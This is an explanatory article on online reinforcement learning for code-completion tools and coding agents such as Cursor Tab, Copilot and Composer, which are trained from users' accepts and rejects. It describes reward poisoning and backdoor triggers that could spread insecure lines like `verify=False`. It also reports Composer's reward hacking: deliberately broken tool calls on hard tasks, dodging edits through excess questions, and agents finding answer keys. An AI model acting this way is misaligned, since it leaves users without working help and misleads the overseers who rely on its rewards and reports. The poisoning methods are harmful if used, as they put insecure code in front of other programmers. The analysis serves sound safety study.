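# Online reinforcement learning in code-completion models and the risk of poisoned rewards

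## Training on stored data and training on live users

A code-completion model is a language model that suggests code in an editor as a programmer types. Most companies train such a model on a stored collection of code, test it, and release it as a finished version. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a different approach, used for Tab, the completion feature in the editor Cursor. The company releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept or reject, and retrains the model on those reactions, all within about two hours. This method, called online reinforcement learning, lets a model adapt quickly to its users. It also lets users influence the model's training, so a user who gives false reactions on purpose could in principle change what the model suggests to everybody else.

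SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company xAI had already used that name in May for its own coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). "Cursor" here means the company and its products as they were when the company published under that name.

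### From finishing a line to doing the whole task

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes three jobs for the model behind Copilot, the coding assistant of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Completion continues the text at the cursor and cannot change what the programmer has already typed. A next edit suggestion rewrites code within a window from two lines above the cursor to five lines below it. A long-distance suggestion proposes a change elsewhere in the file or in another file. Completion accounts for more than 70% of the occasions when Copilot might offer an edit.

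In one of the teams' examples, a programmer working on a small program about penguins has typed "Fa". The older Copilot system always queried its completion model first, and that model could only continue from those letters, so it offered "FastingPenguin". The newer model can also replace text, and it offered "Fish".

To make such a guess, Copilot's model receives the current file, snippets of other code the programmer viewed recently, a history of recent edits, and the cursor position. The model can also return nothing, which the Microsoft teams consider the best response in some situations, because even a correct edit can be unwelcome when it appears.

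A coding agent works on a larger scale. The programmer describes a task, and the agent carries out a long sequence of actions with software tools before returning a result. *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026) describes agents that run for hours on their own virtual machines and return logs, video recordings and live previews for the programmer to review. Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, reports that Cursor had about two and a half times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as Tab users by February 2026. Completion is no longer the main use of Cursor, but it is still the easiest place to see how training on live users works, because each suggestion gets one quick response. Cursor has since applied real-time reinforcement learning to its agent model, Composer, as well.

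### One suggestion and its reward

Suppose a programmer has typed `response = requests.get(url, ` in a Python program that fetches a web page, and has paused. The *context* consists of everything the model receives at that moment, which is the code, the cursor position and the recent edits. The model could complete the line with `timeout=10)`, which makes the program stop waiting if the server sends nothing for ten seconds. It could instead use `verify=False)`, which turns off the check that the server's security certificate is genuine, so an impostor could pose as the server. It could also suggest nothing. Each of these is an action, and the *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each context. For example, it might give 60% to the timeout, 2% to the disabled check, and the rest to other endings and to suggesting nothing.

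The system draws an action according to these probabilities, the editor displays it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. Training software then converts the reaction into a *reward*, a number that training is designed to raise on average. A simple scheme would be +1 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the update that follows as the product of the direction in which to move the model's weights to make that action more probable and a score for how good the action turned out to be. A positive score makes the action more probable in that context, and a negative score makes it less probable. The score is the update's only measure of quality, so if the programmer had accepted `verify=False)`, the update would have raised its probability from 2% whether the programmer was careless, testing against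 a private server, or hostile.

The model uses the same weights for every context, and contexts resemble one another, so the change also affects other people's web requests. Training is meant to generalize in this way, which is also why one user's feedback can affect another user.

A *checkpoint* is one saved version of the weights, which the company can release to users. Suppose checkpoint 41 produced the timeout suggestion. While the company is updating checkpoint 41, the record of that suggestion and its acceptance is *on-policy data*, meaning data from the version being updated. The update produces checkpoint 42, which has slightly different probabilities, so the old record is no longer on-policy. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say Cursor moves quickly because its method needs on-policy data, so after every update it must release the new checkpoint to users to collect more. Lambert describes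 how some algorithms can reuse slightly old data. They reweight each action by how much more or less probable it has become, and they limit the correction so that one old record cannot cause a large change.

### How votes become training

Preference training is the general name for methods that use judgements of a model's outputs to change its weights. In its classic form, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and their votes train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers as the voters would. A common method treats the probability that a voter picks answer A over answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward model then replaces the voters and can score as many new outputs as the trainers choose to generate. Lambert notes that trainers usually also keep a frozen copy of the starting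 model and penalise the model being trained for drifting too far from it.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) drops the reward model. It adjusts the policy directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, again using the frozen copy for comparison. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, used DPO on a completion model built by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. They sampled several completions for the same gap in a file, had another language model judge them good or bad, and trained on the resulting labels. On JetBrains' own benchmark, the share of completions that matched the original code exactly rose from 30% to 43% for the version covering all languages. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) also drops the reward model, and it doesn't need pairs. Each example is a single output marked good or bad, which suits an editor, where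 the programmer usually sees one suggestion and accepts or rejects it. In Cursor's approach, the user's reaction sets the reward directly, without a learned scorer.

### Three ways to run the training

*Offline training* uses a dataset the company collected and fixed beforehand. For Mellum, JetBrains drew on public collections of code, kept files with permissive licences, removed personal details, and sampled from the result to reach about 4 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The training signal came from the programmers who wrote that code and, in the DPO stage, from the judging model. JetBrains' staff could search the data for as long as they liked before training, and outsiders can examine much of the raw material because it is public.

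A mistake in such a dataset reaches users only with the next release, which may be months away. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) lists releases in April, May and November of that year. Over the summer, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the May model.

GitHub also trained that model with reinforcement learning, but whether training is "online" depends on where the reward comes from. GitHub had a large reasoning model grade each suggestion against criteria that its staff wrote and revised, and the unified Copilot model of November 2026 also takes its reward from a language model. Users' reactions help GitHub choose between finished candidates, so users do influence the result, but much less precisely than if their reactions set the reward for each suggestion.

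Stored code, though, omits much of the editing process, which explains why companies keep moving toward training on live users. GitHub first tried to train its next-edit model on internal pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model with no special training. Pull requests record the final code but not the order of the edits or the abandoned attempts, and they contain almost no cases in which the right action was to leave the code alone. GitHub had to record the editing sessions of internal volunteers instead. Zed, which makes a competing editor, had a similar problem with public code history. According to Zed's *How we developed Zeta2*, a language model could reconstruct a plausible sequence of edits from the finished changes, but the sequence lacked the typos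 and second thoughts of real work.

This leads to the next arrangement, *periodic retraining on logged feedback*, in which the company stores its users' sessions and reactions for weeks or months, cleans the log, and trains the next version on it. Zed's approach is close to this. It collects editing contexts only from users who opt in, and only in open-source projects. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports that the training set for Zeta2, its 2026 model, had nearly 100,000 examples, compared with about 500 for its predecessor. Users supplied only the contexts, and a larger model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, produced the edits that Zeta2 learned to imitate. Zed used accepts and rejects after training, when it released the model to a small group and monitored the *accept rate*, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, before widening the release. Zed says it is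 now testing DPO on what users like and dislike, which would use their preferences to update the model's weights.

GitHub could move in the same direction. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) has allowed it to train on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans since 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out; business and enterprise customers are exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* lists feedback among this data. Permission to train on feedback does not show that GitHub uses it to set the reward, and the November model suggests that, for inline suggestions at least, it does not yet.

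With a log, the company's staff can still read, filter and discard examples before they affect the weights. Outsiders can inspect less than they can with public code. Zed published Zeta2's weights but kept the training examples private because users had agreed to training, not publication. Correcting an error again has to wait for the next version. That wait was weeks or months for Zeta2, which Zed launched in March 2026, as Zed's *Zeta2.1* announced the successor by June.

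*Online reinforcement learning* cuts the wait to hours. Users supply the reward, and the company has only the time between two checkpoints to inspect it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in a two-hour cycle. Even if only a small fraction end in a displayed suggestion, no team of people could read the results before the next update. Software could filter them, and staff could read a sample. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe no such step, but Cursor may still have had one, since their subject was the learning method. Nobody can approve the full dataset before training starts, either, because each batch depends on how the previous checkpoint behaved.

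An error can therefore pass from users' reactions into a released model in the same afternoon. Bad updates can also be repaired quickly, because when programmers reject the resulting suggestions, the next cycle corrects the model even if nobody at the company notices the problem. This correction fails for errors that users accept. They might well accept a suggestion that disables a certificate check, for example, because the program runs and the page loads.

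### Poisoned data, poisoned rewards and backdoors

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts any attack on the training or fine-tuning of a language model as poisoning. *Data poisoning* means planting harmful examples in the text or code on which a company trains. An attacker might publish many small projects whose web requests all switch off the certificate check, and hope that the next big collection of public code includes them. *Reward poisoning* means giving false feedback. The attacker accepts the suggestion to switch off the check whenever it appears, and rejects the safe alternatives. Unlike a data poisoner, who writes the bad code, a reward poisoner can only accept or reject code that the model has produced. Offline training on public code exposes a company mainly to planted examples. Training on live users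 also exposes it to false feedback, and because the code in the user's editor becomes the model's context, an attacker can choose both the context for a suggestion and the feedback on it.

Either attack can produce a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when a certain *trigger* is in the context. Fendley and colleagues cite early experiments in which the trigger was a meaningless string such as "cf", and later ones in which it was a sentence structure or a topic. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so tests that lack it will not reveal the backdoor. Researchers therefore measure both the *attack success rate*, which is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and the model's performance on clean prompts, which a careful attacker tries to leave unchanged. They also report the *poisoning rate*, the share of training examples that come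 from the attacker, because an attack that needs half the dataset is of little practical concern. In a code editor, the trigger could be ordinary text such as the name of one company's internal library, and the bad suggestion would then appear only to programmers who use that library.

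## How accepted and rejected suggestions change the model

The effect a false reaction can have on a model depends on how the company uses users' reactions to suggestions. In the method Cursor published in September 2025, reactions change the code the model writes. JetBrains has used reactions more narrowly, to train separate filters that hide or show another model's suggestions.

### One cycle of Cursor Tab

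Tab runs every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, which is how it reaches more than 400 million requests a day. On each request the model predicts the user's next action, and the editor displays the prediction only if the model is confident enough. The user accepts it or carries on without it, training software turns many such reactions into one update of the weights, and Cursor releases the new checkpoint. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain put the time needed to release a checkpoint and gather data for the next step at 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. (Cursor's later cycle for its coding agent takes about five hours.)

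### When a suggestion is worth showing

Sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, however good the model is, because the code so far does not contain enough information. Cursor wanted the model to suggest nothing at such moments. Its published example gives a reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

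0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns +0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Making no suggestion earns 0, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The company can choose any threshold. To make the model show a suggestion only when its probability of acceptance exceeds c, the company sets the reward at 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. The average reward is then p − c, where p is the acceptance rate in the feedback. The simpler scheme of +1 and −1 gives an average of 2p − 1, which means a threshold of 50%. Because p is calculated from the feedback, false acceptances can raise a bad suggestion above the threshold.

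The 25% threshold is only an illustration. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility that the model will jump to another place in the code and suggest more edits there. The company has described these additions but has not published the full formula.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, propose basing the threshold on the programmer's time. A suggestion takes time to wait for and read, and accepting it saves the difference between the time needed to write the code by hand and the time needed to correct the suggested version. The break-even probability of acceptance is the waiting and reading time divided by the time an acceptance saves. If reading takes three seconds, there is no wait, and an acceptance saves twelve seconds, the break-even probability is 25%. In practice the threshold should differ from one suggestion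 to the next, but Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict reading time from their data, so they predicted acceptance instead.

### How the weights change

To raise the average reward, training software has to work out which way to move each of the model's weights. Cursor relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, s for the context, and a for the action, which is either a suggestion or silence. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy takes action a in context s, and R(s, a) is the reward. J(θ) is the average reward over the contexts that come from users and the actions the model takes in them. ∇ is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that shows how fast a quantity changes as that weight increases. E is an average over contexts from users and actions drawn from the policy.

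This is the update Lambert describes, which multiplies a direction by a score, here the reward, and averages over many actions. In a single context, the average reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over every possible action, and its gradient is the sum of ∇π(a)R(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), each term in the gradient can be written as π(a)R(a)∇log π(a), where π(a) is how often the model takes action a. Writing the gradient with the logarithm lets the company estimate it by letting the model act and averaging R(a)∇log π(a) over the actions it takes, without trying every possible suggestion or needing a theory of why users accept them.

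Suppose the model has only one suggestion to offer in a certain kind of context and shows it half the time. If a single number controls this probability through the function σ, the gradient of the log-probability of showing the suggestion with respect to that number is 0.5. Out of 100 such occasions, the model shows the suggestion 50 times. With a reward of 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each rejection, 20 acceptances contribute 20 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 7.5 to the update, and 30 rejections contribute 30 × 0.5 × (−0.25) = −3.75. The total is 3.75, so the update makes the suggestion more frequent. With 5 acceptances and 45 rejections, the total is −3.75, and the suggestion becomes rarer.

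The 50 silent occasions contribute nothing in either case, because their reward is 0. The model makes suggestions less often only because rejections lower the probability of particular suggestions. As a result, a suggestion can almost disappear. Once the model rarely shows it, users have few chances to accept it and raise its probability again, even if they would now welcome it. Policy gradient methods therefore need the model to keep behaving somewhat randomly, so that it occasionally tries actions to which it currently gives a low probability.

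### Why the reactions have to be fresh

In the derivation, π(a) is the probability of a suggestion under the policy that the software is about to update. Suppose checkpoint 41 suggests `verify=False)` in 2% of certain contexts, and an update raises this to 10% in checkpoint 42. If the software averages over checkpoint 41's log as though it came from checkpoint 42, reactions to that suggestion get a fifth of the influence they should have. The log also has no reactions to suggestions that checkpoint 41 never made. Cursor releases new checkpoints frequently to avoid these problems.

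The alternative is the reweighting that Lambert describes, with a ratio of five for this suggestion. Recent experiments suggest that it works if the ratio is capped. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model of about one billion parameters that learned to solve school mathematics problems. The experimenters spread each batch of answers over 32 updates, so by the end the answers were 32 versions old. With capped ratios, final accuracy was 52% to 54%, about the same as the 52.6% from fresh data. Runs that ignored the age of the data, or corrected for it without a cap, lost 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports less encouraging results for an eight-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell under all three training algorithms as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

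Neither experiment used live users, so they provide little evidence of how well Tab would work with older data. But they suggest that a two-hour cycle is partly an engineering choice. A company that wanted more time to inspect its feedback could slow the cycle and correct for the delay, though quality would probably drop somewhat.

GitHub Copilot gets fresh training data without involving users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes the same kind of policy gradient, but in the main training recipe the model writes eight responses to each stored editing context, and an automatic grader built around a language model passes or fails each one. The training software then compares each result with a baseline computed from all eight. Because the trainers can generate new responses at any time, they can get on-policy data without releasing a checkpoint. The released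 model was trained for 3,280 steps. If each of Tab's cycles supplies one step, Cursor would need roughly seven to nine months to complete as many, although each of Tab's steps can draw on far more data.

Copilot's users still have some influence on the reward. The Microsoft teams compared the grader's judgments with users' recorded reactions and had a coding agent revise the grader's instructions over 24 rounds to reduce the disagreements. A false reaction could in principle affect Copilot's training, but it would first have to change the instructions the grader uses to judge every suggestion.

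### What Cursor gained

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. Cursor did not publish the underlying accept rates, but if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new model would show 79 and users would again accept about 30. The number they did not accept would fall from 70 to 49. On these figures, the main benefit was fewer interruptions, and the amount of useful code may have changed little. Accepted suggestions could also have become longer or shorter, which the two percentages do not measure.

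A model can also learn when to stay silent without live user feedback. *Building a Snowflake-Native SQL Autocomplete Model* (2026) describes how Snowflake, a data-platform company, trained a completion model for database queries with a language model as the source of reward. Users' accept rate rose from 17.80% to 26.35%, while the new model made 20% more suggestions. This is a larger relative improvement in accept rate than Cursor reported for Tab, but the comparison is loose because Snowflake also changed the training examples and the size of the model.

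### Using reactions to train a filter

Before Tab, companies usually handled unwanted suggestions with a second, much smaller model. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar took apart the editor extension of an early version of GitHub Copilot and found a filter that scored each context before the extension contacted the main model. The filter used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Its 11 features included the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. A closing bracket lowered the score and an opening bracket raised it, which makes sense because code that ends in a closing bracket is more likely to be complete. The extension did not send the request if the score was below a threshold, set to 15% by default. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that the score estimated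 the chance of acceptance, but GitHub's training target is unknown.

Mozannar and colleagues built a system to hide suggestions that programmers would probably reject, using records of 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. One model estimated the chance of acceptance from the code alone, and where that was not enough, a second model also examined the suggestion. On records held out of training, the system could have hidden about 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those.

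JetBrains has tested such filters on real users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) describes a *trigger*, which determines whether to request a completion, and a *filter*, which can hide a completion after the main model has written it. Both learn from logs in which an accepted completion counts as positive and an ignored or dismissed one as negative. The company compared groups of users with and without each model. In the trigger test, both groups also had the filter.

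| Model and language | Users in the two groups | Accept rate | Cancel rate | Share of code written by completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

All changes are relative, and an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant. The cancel rate is the share of displayed completions that users actively dismissed, for example with the escape key.

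The filter raised the accept rate by a third to almost a half without improving the code the model wrote. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) similarly reports that the accept rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after the researchers began filtering on programmers' recent behaviour, with the same model writing the suggestions. A company can therefore raise its accept rate just by showing fewer suggestions. This makes Tab's 28% increase hard to interpret, because some or all of it could have come from such filtering.

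Filtering also biases the data a product collects. Users can't react to a hidden suggestion, so the logs contain mostly suggestions that the old filter let through. To collect unbiased training data, JetBrains has to switch off the existing models for some users, who get a noticeably worse product in the meantime. Cursor wanted to avoid a separate filter and use what the Tab model had already learned about the code. De Moor and colleagues mention Tab as a promising alternative that might remove the need for a trigger.

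An attacker can do more damage in Tab's design than in one that uses reactions only to train a filter. Suppose again that the main model writes `verify=False)` in 2% of web requests, and that a hostile user accepts it every time. The filter may learn to show this suggestion whenever it appears and, with enough false rejections, to hide the safe alternatives. Almost every suggestion that other programmers see in that situation could then be the bad one, but they would still see it in only about 2% of web requests, because the main model's weights have not changed. The attacker cannot make the filter produce an insecure line that the main model would never write. In Tab's design, the same false acceptances raise the 2% rate, and each increase gives the attacker more chances to accept the suggestion.

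A filter that chooses among several candidate suggestions would fall between these cases. It could not write new code, but false feedback could make it pick the worst of, say, ten candidates every time, so users would see rare bad suggestions more often.

### An open reproduction

Cursor has not released Tab's training code, so outsiders cannot run experiments on it. The closest public equivalent comes from the developers of RLinf, an open reinforcement learning framework, a month after Cursor's post. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how they connected Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open code model, to Continue, an open-source coding assistant that runs as a plugin in VS Code. The standard plugin did not report users' reactions, so they modified it to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes another edit or does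 not press Tab within 10 seconds.

A user who spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion, or who stops to answer the phone, is therefore counted as having rejected it. Cursor must also have a rule for counting rejections, but it has not published one. These rules matter because a reward of −0.25 has the same effect on the weights whether the user was on the phone or the suggestion was wrong.

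The developers also had to change the learning algorithm. GRPO, a popular method, samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average, much as Copilot's training does. A live user sees one suggestion in each context and reacts once, so there is no group to compare. The developers instead used a simplified form of PPO, an algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy, and used the reaction itself as the score for the action. They acknowledge that this makes the updates noisier. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and relied on a low learning rate to stop the model from forgetting its earlier training.

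The reported improvement came from training with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in place of live users, because the developers did not have enough of them. They trained on 3,000 Python examples and tested on 1,000 more, with scores from 0 to 10. The small model's average rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a model from the same family with about twenty times as many parameters. Since a language model stood in for the users and also marked the test, this is good evidence that the software works and that the model learned to write completions that the judge scored highly, but weak evidence that programmers would prefer them. The setup is still useful for research on poisoning, because anyone can simulate honest and hostile users and see how the weights change. RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent* supplies a test program that requests completions and submits feedback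 as the plugin would.

### What acceptance leaves out

Both Tab and its reproduction treat acceptance as a measure of quality. Acceptance is informative, since programmers seldom accept code that is obviously useless to them, but it also depends on things unrelated to the code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 66,329 interactions at a large technology company in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. Two of the strongest predictors of acceptance were the version of the editor and the share of earlier suggestions that the developer had accepted. A small neural network using such features was right 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions, while a large language model asked directly to predict acceptance did no better than chance.

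Whether programmers accept a suggestion is also related to their state of mind. In a smaller study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking or looking something up. A model predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy using these labels, compared with 62% without them. The way suggestions are displayed also affects reactions. When the Microsoft teams stopped Copilot's editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different visual form, dismissals fell by 22% with no change to the model.

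Optimising for acceptance can also favour suggestions that are too short. The first line of a ten-line suggestion is more likely to be right than all ten lines, so a model can earn more acceptances by offering one line at a time. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems with known solutions. They trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to find the highest-rated opening portion of each correct solution. When the context already included at least one line of the solution, that portion was no more than the first fifth of the code they offered for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible accept rate and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Cursor's adjustment for size may be meant to counter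 this.

Programmers also accept suggestions before using the code, and often rewrite or delete it afterward. Thakkar found that early versions of Copilot therefore checked whether accepted code was still there at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters survive. A reward based only on acceptance would not reflect a drop in how much code survives. When the Microsoft teams tested their unified model without changes to the editor, the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but the number of characters still present after 30 seconds fell by 13%.

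Even code that developers keep may not save them time. De Moor and colleagues cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had made them about 20% slower.

Security is the most serious omission from a reward based on acceptance. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, point out that a program can do everything its user asked and still contain a security flaw. A company can run tests on larger programming tasks, but a completion is often a fragment that does not run on its own, so trainers usually rely on indirect measures of quality such as acceptance. That measure catches a flaw only if the user notices it in the second or two before deciding whether to press Tab.

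Users often miss security flaws in suggested code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions with 14 developers, most of whom said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. None mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two caught security problems without being told to look. These developers were writing prompts and reviewing the results, which leaves more time for thought than deciding whether to accept a completion. In a survey reported in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81% of respondents had seen insecure next edit suggestions, and 13% saw them more than ten times a day. Those figures include only the flaws that people noticed. An earlier user study, summarised in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), found that people with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code and were more confident in it.

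Models also make many insecure suggestions that developers might accept. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites tests by Wessling in which 45% of code samples from AI models failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better than older ones. Cursor's example reward gives +0.75 for an accepted `verify=False)`, the same as for the safe version. The insecure line may also stay in the file for years, so a check of how many suggested characters remain would count it as a success.

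## Coding agents trained from live sessions, and rewards that went wrong without an attacker

A coding agent gives its users much more to react to than a completion model does. Composer, Cursor's own agent model, may read a dozen files, run terminal commands and edit code in several places before the user replies, and each step adds to the context for the next. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method behind Tab to this model. Composer twice learned to avoid difficult work because of a flaw in the reward, although nobody was attacking it.

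### One cycle of Composer

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer very closely, but they simulate users less accurately, and a language model that plays the user introduces its own errors. Training on real sessions avoids this problem.

In each cycle, software in the editor records what users do after Composer responds. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, distils them into rewards, and uses those to update all the model's weights. The new checkpoint must then pass a *release gate*, a set of tests that includes CursorBench, a private collection of engineering tasks. If the results show no significant drop, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day.

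Cursor has not published Composer's reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from spring 2026, Federico Cassano, who led Cursor's research on Composer 2, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. He also called live training inefficient, because a live user sees one attempt at each task, while a simulation allows 16 or 128, and because the company's processors sit idle while it waits for fresh data. The model also has to be good before live training starts, since people who dislike a model stop using it and supply no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation first. Cassano's fellow guest, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks, called the live stage the "cherry on top".

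This limits how much of Composer's ability depends on its users. It is less reassuring about security, because a model that can already write `verify=False)` needs only a little more training to write it more often.

Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If these changes are relative, a survival rate of 80% would have risen to about 82%. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error, so some of the improvement could be chance. Survival is a better measure than acceptance, but a model can still raise it by attempting only edits that users are unlikely to undo.

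### How Composer learned to avoid hard tasks

*Reward hacking* means that a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into needlessly small functions to improve its complexity score. Live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, because a flaw anywhere in the system that records sessions and turns them into rewards can affect what the model learns.

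The first flaw involved tool calls, the structured requests by which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Composer sometimes produced calls too malformed for the editor to run, and Cursor discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could bring.

Broken calls can become more common without ever earning a positive reward. Suppose that on a certain kind of hard task, Composer makes a real attempt 99% of the time and a broken call 1% of the time. A fifth of the attempts succeed, a success earns +1 and a failure −1, so the average attempt earns −0.6. As in the earlier calculation for Tab, a single number controls the probability of an attempt. At 99%, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.01 for an attempt and −0.99 for a broken call. Over 100 such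 tasks, the attempts contribute 99 × 0.01 × (−0.6), or about −0.59, and the broken call contributes nothing because Cursor has discarded it. The total is negative, so attempts become rarer and broken calls, the only alternative, become more common.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the same illustration, the one broken call now contributes −0.99 × (−1) = +0.99. The total becomes about +0.40, and attempts become more common again. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor noticed the problem. They describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the calculation is the same whether or not the model intended them.

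Discarding unusable data acted as part of the reward here, though it looks like routine cleaning. Any rule that discards examples, including a filter meant to remove suspicious feedback, can do the same if the model's behaviour can trigger it.

The second flaw was harder to see because the resulting behaviour was often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write, and it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited, and without intervention the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

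Cursor has not published the quirk, but a reward with this property is easy to construct. If the reward were the average quality of the model's edits, dropping the riskiest remaining edit would always raise it, until almost none were left. Tab's example reward avoids this problem because any suggestion above the 25% threshold earns more than making no suggestion.

Cursor caught the decline in Composer's editing rate by monitoring the model's behaviour, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It has published a chart of the rate over time but not the new reward formula. A company that tracked only the share of edits users kept could have mistaken the decline for progress, since the edits Composer stopped making were the ones users were most likely to undo.

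Rewards can go wrong in similar ways without live users. Grok 4.7 missed its planned release date of 12 September 2026. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) gives a possible reason: reinforcement learning had penalised long responses too heavily, so the model gave up on difficult tasks too early and did not check its work carefully. In that case, the developers found the fault before release.

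### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, but in live training it faces users who want their work done and react badly when it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

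In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, described agents that looked up the answers to simulated tasks. Some searched a project's version history for the solution, and others looked online for copies of public tests with the answers. Cursor had to delete the history before each run and restrict which websites the agents could reach. A real user's task usually has no answer key to find, and if the user's own version history does contain the solution, finding it is a legitimate way to do the task.

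The second half holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of Composer's cases it did not. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had excluded those sessions from training, so their annoyance could not correct the model. Users who were asked too many questions could not correct it either, because the reward did not penalize asking. Cursor's staff had to find both problems and change the reward. Having live users probably made that easier, because the flaws in the reward led to an agent that visibly failed to do its job.

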